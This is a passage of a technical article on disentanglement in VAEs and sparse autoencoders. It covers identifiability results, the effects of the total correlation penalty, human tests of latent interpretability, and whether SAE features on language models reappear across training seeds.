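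Suppose size moves the picture by 3 per unit and position moves it by 1, in perpendicular directions. For the disentangled code, the product of these distances, L₁L₂, is 3. After a 45-degree rotation, each latent moves the picture by √5, so the product is 5 and the noise does 67% more damage at the same KL cost. In general, the product is smallest when the latents move the picture in perpendicular directions. If size and position move the picture by the same amount, the rotated directions are also perpendicular, so the product does not change and there is no preference for the disentangled code.

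This bias selects perpendicular directions, which may not match the factors a person would name. Researchers later studied when they do. Horan, Richardson and Weiss proved in 2021 that the factors are recoverable if the map from factors to data is a local isometry, meaning it preserves small distances. Reizinger and colleagues in 2022 and Allen in 2024 proved that the diagonal posterior pushes VAEs towards perpendicular effects.

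### Identifiability from perpendicular effects

Simon and colleagues based a general proof of identifiability on this property. Their main assumption is that the Jacobian of the function that turns factors into data has perpendicular columns at every point. Each column lists how fast every pixel changes as one factor increases. They also assume that the function is smooth and invertible, and they add a technical condition that excludes effects that appear only when several factors vary together.

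They proved two results under these conditions:

- If the factors are independent and at most one is Gaussian, the data determine them up to reordering and rescaling.
- If the factors are dependent, the same holds provided that each has a bounded range and every combination of values can occur.

The second result drops the assumption of independent factors on which FactorVAE and beta-TCVAE rest.

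Part of the proof is geometric. After rescaling, the possible factor values fill a cube, as do the values of any other code that fits the data. The map from one cube to the other must take faces to faces. Together with the perpendicular columns, this forces each latent to depend on a single factor along the edges of the cube. The smoothness and technical conditions extend this result to the interior.

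Simon and colleagues present their work as a challenge to claims that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible, but it is consistent with the 2019 theorem. The theorem allows any function from factors to images, whereas they assume that the factors move the picture in perpendicular directions, which is an inductive bias of the kind the theorem requires. In the example with effects of 3 and 1, the rotated code still fits the data perfectly, but the assumption excludes it because its two latents no longer move the picture in perpendicular directions. With equal effects, the rotated code would satisfy the assumption, and if both factors were also Gaussian, nothing would distinguish it from the original. The first result therefore allows only one Gaussian factor.

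### How much of the work does the TC penalty do?

The same authors argue that TC cannot be the main reason why VAEs disentangle. They compare VAEs with normalizing flows, invertible networks that map data to codes with a simple prior. Training a flow minimizes the KL divergence from the data distribution to the model's distribution. Because the network is invertible, this divergence equals KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)), which is the sum of TC and the dimension-wise KL. Training therefore pushes a flow's latents towards independence, as it does a VAE's, but flows do not generally disentangle. The comparison is suggestive at best for images, because a flow needs as many latents as there are pixel values, while a VAE may have only ten.

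Simon and colleagues ran a more direct test by removing the suspected bias from beta-VAE. They replaced its diagonal posterior with a flow, which can represent tilted and curved distributions, and left the rest of the model and its training unchanged. The table gives averages over ten seeds.

| Model | MIG, dSprites | MIG, Shapes3D | FactorVAE score, dSprites | FactorVAE score, Shapes3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
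| Beta-VAE | 0.107 | 0.228 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| FactorVAE | 0.164 | 0.298 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Beta-TCVAE | 0.178 | 0.290 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Beta-VAE with flow posterior | 0.044 | 0.062 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

With a more flexible posterior, beta-VAE lost more than half its MIG on dSprites and nearly three quarters on Shapes3D. Such a posterior can match the independent prior more closely, so the scores should have risen if independence were what mattered. On dSprites, the loss of 0.063 is about as large as the advantage of the two TC methods over beta-VAE, and on Shapes3D the loss is more than twice the advantage. The advantage is also less certain, because the standard deviation between seeds on dSprites was about 0.07 for each of the three standard methods. The experiment did not test FactorVAE or beta-TCVAE without the diagonal posterior, so it does not show how much a TC penalty could achieve without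 it.

### Do real data have perpendicular effects?

The white squares show how the assumption selects one description. Growing a square about its centre lights up pixels along both its left and right edges. Moving it right lights up pixels on the right and darkens pixels on the left. Multiplying the two changes pixel by pixel and adding the results gives 0, so size and the position of the centre have perpendicular effects. The effects of size and the position of the left edge are not perpendicular, because growing the square with its left edge fixed and moving it right both light up pixels on the right.

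Other factors that people readily distinguish fail the test. Painting a grey wall a lighter shade and turning up the lamp both brighten the same pixels, so their effects overlap. Simon and colleagues would not count this as a counterexample, since their definition of a meaningful factor requires perpendicular effects. But the proof guarantees recovery only of factors that fit this definition, and a user may want others. Even dSprites does not strictly qualify, because shape is discrete and the symmetry of some shapes makes the function from factors to images non-invertible.

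The condition for dependent factors can also fail. The paper gives the example of altitude and temperature, where a heated room on a mountain is possible but may not appear in the data set. The paper tests the theory by training 720 flows on artificial data with three, six or nine factors. Ordinary flows fitted the data but did not recover the factors, whereas flows with an added penalty for non-perpendicular effects often recovered them almost perfectly, even when the factors were dependent. All the data came from functions built to satisfy the main assumption, and the paper describes enforcing that assumption efficiently in high dimensions as an open problem.

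## The hope that disentangled models would be interpretable

Much of the interest in disentanglement came from the idea that people could understand a model built this way. Kim and Mnih open their paper by saying that learning interpretable representations "has important consequences for artificial intelligence". Chen and colleagues suggest that beta-TCVAE "discovers more interpretable representations than existing methods". Neither paper spells out the reasoning, but it amounts to this:

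1. Data vary in a few ways that mean something to people.
2. Training can give each of these factors its own latent.
3. A person can then read, check and edit the model one latent at a time.

The dSprites data have a few meaningful factors by construction. It is less clear that photographs or handwriting do, since nobody has a list of their factors. Kim and Mnih favor learning without labels partly because human labels may leave out factors that people find hard to identify. A latent for such a factor would be a discovery, but a person reading the latent code would struggle to name it.

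The impossibility theorem and the large differences between seeds count mainly against the claim that training can give each factor its own latent. Correlated factors are a further obstacle. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 result by Träuble and colleagues that a perfectly disentangled model of correlated data does not achieve the best possible fit. Training will therefore not favour such a model without strong inductive biases.

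### What latent traversals show

In 2018, the evidence that people could interpret a latent code came from latent traversals, the usual check, in which a researcher varies one latent and watches how the decoded image changes. If only the object's size changes, the researcher labels that latent "size".

Chen and colleagues named their 15 attributes of celebrity faces this way, including skin colour, face width and hue. They moved latents up to six standard deviations from the mean, far beyond the values common in training. At these extremes, beta-TCVAE could generate a completely bald head or a narrow face, which beta-VAE had difficulty doing. It could also produce rare combinations, such as bald women.

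People chose these names by looking at the pictures after training. Chen and colleagues started from beta-TCVAE's latents and showed the most similar ones from beta-VAE, so their comparison could not reveal attributes that only beta-VAE had separated. A latent that has a name may also not be useful for editing. Moustaches and glasses shared a latent, for example, so a user could not set them separately.

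A traversal also shows a latent's effect on only one starting image, and the effect may differ on others. In the chair images, for example, the beta-VAE latent for leg style did not seem to change every chair in the same way. Kim and Mnih concede that traversals reveal little about how robust their method is. In 2019, after finding no reliable gain in data efficiency, Locatello and colleagues named interpretability as one of the more promising places to look for a practical benefit, but they did not evaluate it.

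### Tests with human subjects

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, tested whether people could use the latents. Participants saw two images from the same model and had to make the first match the second by moving sliders, one for each of the first image's latents. Someone who understands the sliders can go straight to the right ones instead of trying each in turn and watching the match score.

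To validate the task, Ross and colleagues first used models whose interpretability they could assume. On dSprites, they compared a decoder controlled by the true factors, a VAE, and an ordinary autoencoder trained only to reconstruct its input. Fifteen people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk solved 75% of the problems with the true factors, 51% with the VAE and 15% with the autoencoder.

A second task was closer to reading a traversal. Participants saw an image and guessed whether one latent had a low, medium or high value, using either traversals or sets of example images. This task did not clearly separate the models. On artificial time series, people using example images were right 81% of the time for the autoencoder and only 65% for the true factors. Participants who thought aloud said they matched pictures by eye without working out what the latent meant. Separately, some true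 factors were hard to judge because a rotation near zero looks the same as one near a full turn. If people can answer questions about a traversal without understanding the model, a convincing traversal is weak evidence that they understand it.

Ross and colleagues then used the slider task on handwritten digits, which have no known factors. Each model had five continuous latents and its own group of 15 participants. One version of beta-TCVAE also had a discrete latent trained with digit labels.

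| Model | Problems solved | Difficulty, rated 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 38% | 5.6 |
| VAE | 40% | 5.9 |
| InfoGAN | 51% | 5.7 |
| Beta-TCVAE | 62% | 5.0 |
| Beta-TCVAE with digit labels | 73% | 3.4 |

This is fairly direct but weak evidence that a total correlation (TC) penalty can help people. The reported means and standard deviations imply a p-value of about 0.01 for beta-TCVAE against the autoencoder, which is above the threshold of 0.00011 that Ross and colleagues set because they ran 435 tests. Beta-TCVAE also reconstructed digits less accurately than the autoencoder, so it may have produced fewer distinct images, which would make a target easier to reach by chance. Ross and colleagues reply that the version with labels did better than the version without, even though it reconstructed digits more accurately, but this does not rule out that explanation for the difference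 between beta-TCVAE and the autoencoder.

The study excluded anyone who solved none of the seven problems, which probably also made the gap look smaller, because people are more likely to fail every problem when the model is confusing. With ten latents, 88% of participants remained for the labelled model and 42% for the autoencoder.

In a smaller study, students could type a name beside each slider. They wrote "thickness", "0-1", "closedness" and "2-0" for one beta-TCVAE latent, and "number", "Digit", "Class" and "digit" for the latent trained on digit labels. Of the models, people best understood the one that had received labels. Eight of the ten students found beta-TCVAE easier to understand than the autoencoder, but they often disagreed on what to name its latents.

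### Sparse autoencoders

Readable latents in a VAE help researchers understand only that VAE. Researchers who want to understand a large language model start with a network already trained for another purpose. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, contrast this with disentanglement research, which learns a representation from scratch. A common tool for explaining a trained network is the sparse autoencoder (SAE).

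At each layer, a language model represents each token, a word or part of a word, as a list of numbers called activations. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so reading the numbers one by one does not work well. An SAE rewrites the activation vector x as a weighted sum:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_K d_K

Each d is a learned direction, usually called a feature, and the features together form a dictionary. Nearly all the weights z are zero for any one token. In the common TopK design, the encoder keeps the k largest weights and sets the rest to zero. A typical small SAE represents 768 activations with 40 features from a dictionary of 4,096.

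Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a similar aim to FactorVAE and beta-TCVAE but make a different assumption. FactorVAE and beta-TCVAE are designed to describe every image with the same ten or so latents, which should vary independently. An SAE is designed to learn thousands of features, only a few of which apply at a time, and its objective does not require them to be independent.

Sparsity excludes the rotated codes behind the 2019 theorem. Rotating the code (3, 0) by 45 degrees gives (2.12, −2.12), which has two non-zero entries instead of one. But a large dictionary can still allow different codes with the same number of features for one activation. Suppose it contains the directions a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.71, 0.71). The activation (2, 1) equals both 2a + b and, up to rounding, a + 1.41c. Both codes use two features and reconstruct the activation equally well, but a person would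 interpret them differently.

### Different seeds, different features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether SAEs find a unique set of features. Some researchers had hoped to list every feature in a model and then check safety properties, such as that the model will never lie. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if pairing by encoder direction and pairing by decoder direction gave it the same partner, both with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

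Only 30% of the features were shared for SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B. The figure was 42% for SAEs with about 32,000 features trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M. Even when nine SAEs were compared, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others. Larger dictionaries lowered the overlap and longer training raised it.

Many of the unshared features were easy to explain. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted its activity well. The feature matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to something else. As with traversals, describing a feature well after training does not show that another run would find it.

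Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. They cite a theorem under which sparse codes determine the dictionary up to reordering and rescaling. The theorem requires exact reconstruction, sufficiently varied data and a dictionary in which no two sparse codes give the same result. The dictionary of a, b and c fails the last condition. They argue that training a TopK SAE brings it closer to meeting these conditions. On language-model activations, the paired features of their TopK SAEs had an average similarity of 0.80.

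The theorem gives little assurance at realistic sizes. With 4,096 features and 40 active at a time, it guarantees a unique answer only with more than 10¹⁹⁰ examples. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem does not establish that. The average of 0.80 is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's lower figures, because an average can be high while many pairs fall below a threshold.

### Attempts to make the codes agree

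Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that some dictionaries are ambiguous. For any continuous encoder that uses all the features of such a dictionary, another encoder can reconstruct the data within the same error while activating different features for part of it. Two SAEs could therefore learn the same dictionary and still describe the same text differently.

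The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, not that training produces them, so the authors also measured how well trained SAEs agree. They paired the features of two SAEs and compared which ones were active for the same input. Their overlap score is the number of features active in both codes divided by the number active in either. They tried three changes, each added to the previous ones:

- They allowed negative weights, so that a direction and its opposite no longer need two features.
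- They added a penalty that keeps features likely to interact close to perpendicular.
- They replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines the code over five steps.

The synthetic data came from a known dictionary of 4,096 random directions.

| SAE | Code overlap, synthetic data | Code overlap, Pythia-160M | Dictionary similarity, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.813 |
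| With negative weights | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.873 |
| With perpendicularity penalty | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.858 |
| With five-step encoder | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.797 |

Together, the three changes solved the problem on synthetic data but not on the language model. Each code has 40 active features, so an overlap of 0.398 means that two standard SAEs agree on about 23 of them, while two SAEs of the best variant agree on about 31. The standard SAEs had a dictionary similarity of 0.813, close to the figure that Song and colleagues found encouraging, even though the SAEs' codes differed considerably.

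The five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error on Pythia-160M and also the lowest overlap. Nelson and colleagues attribute the low overlap to the difficulty of optimizing the encoder. Whatever the cause, accurate reconstruction is a poor guide to whether the features would reappear. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same gap between reconstruction and overlap when they varied the amount of training data. On Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its features strictly matched features of the larger run. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

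### Reproducible subspaces

Features that fail to reappear may still have something in common across runs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if a similar one appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, who used other models and also required the encoder directions to match.

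The authors removed four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features are active less often. Removing the unstable features still did much less harm to reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing the stable ones. The unstable features also tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation and fragments of words.

Together, the unstable features of one run occupied much the same subspace as those of another. Similarly, two people who describe positions on the same floor using differently rotated axes will get different coordinates. The same effect appeared in an experiment with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a shared two-dimensional plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

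This makes the disagreement between runs less arbitrary, but we still can't read features one by one, because each name applies to a single axis and the choice of axis depends on the seed. The shared subspace in GPT-2 is also large, with an effective dimension of around 60% of the full activation space, so knowing it narrows the possibilities only moderately. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

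Their control experiment supports checking whether features are stable as well as naming them. They trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Automatically generated explanations of the features could still score well, but the share of stable features fell sharply.

### Usefulness without uniqueness

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses. Song and colleagues object that if features change with every run, researchers must interpret them again each time. Nelson and colleagues add that if two SAEs suggest different mechanisms for the same behaviour, they cannot both be right.

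Which view is reasonable depends on the purpose. Researchers who claim to have listed all of a model's concepts need a unique answer, but they can test directly whether a feature helps detect one known concept. In such a test on Pythia-160M, the four SAEs that Nelson and colleagues compared all scored between 90.6% and 90.9%, although their overlaps differed. The standard SAE was also the best of the four at removing a misleading cue from a classifier.

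Editing is a harder test for an SAE than for a VAE. A VAE's decoder builds the image from the latents alone, so changing an informative latent changes the image. A language model is trained without the SAE, so a feature that tracks a concept may play little part in how the model uses that concept. Menon and colleagues trained small language models on artificial grammars and found an SAE feature that was active only on adjectives. Setting this feature to values across its whole range had almost no effect on how many adjectives the model produced.

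Mueller and colleagues found the opposite problem, that edits affected too much. They generated sentences with four labelled properties: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most SAE features were associated with only one property, and the SAEs did well on a standard disentanglement score. But each property was spread over many features, and changing one feature generally affected several properties, even when the properties were uncorrelated in the SAE's training data.

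Menon and colleagues tried a remedy from research on VAEs, where pairs of related images had helped models separate factors. They used pairs of tokens from the same sequence to reward features that influence the model's output. In their small artificial languages, the resulting SAEs often had features that were both interpretable and effective when edited.
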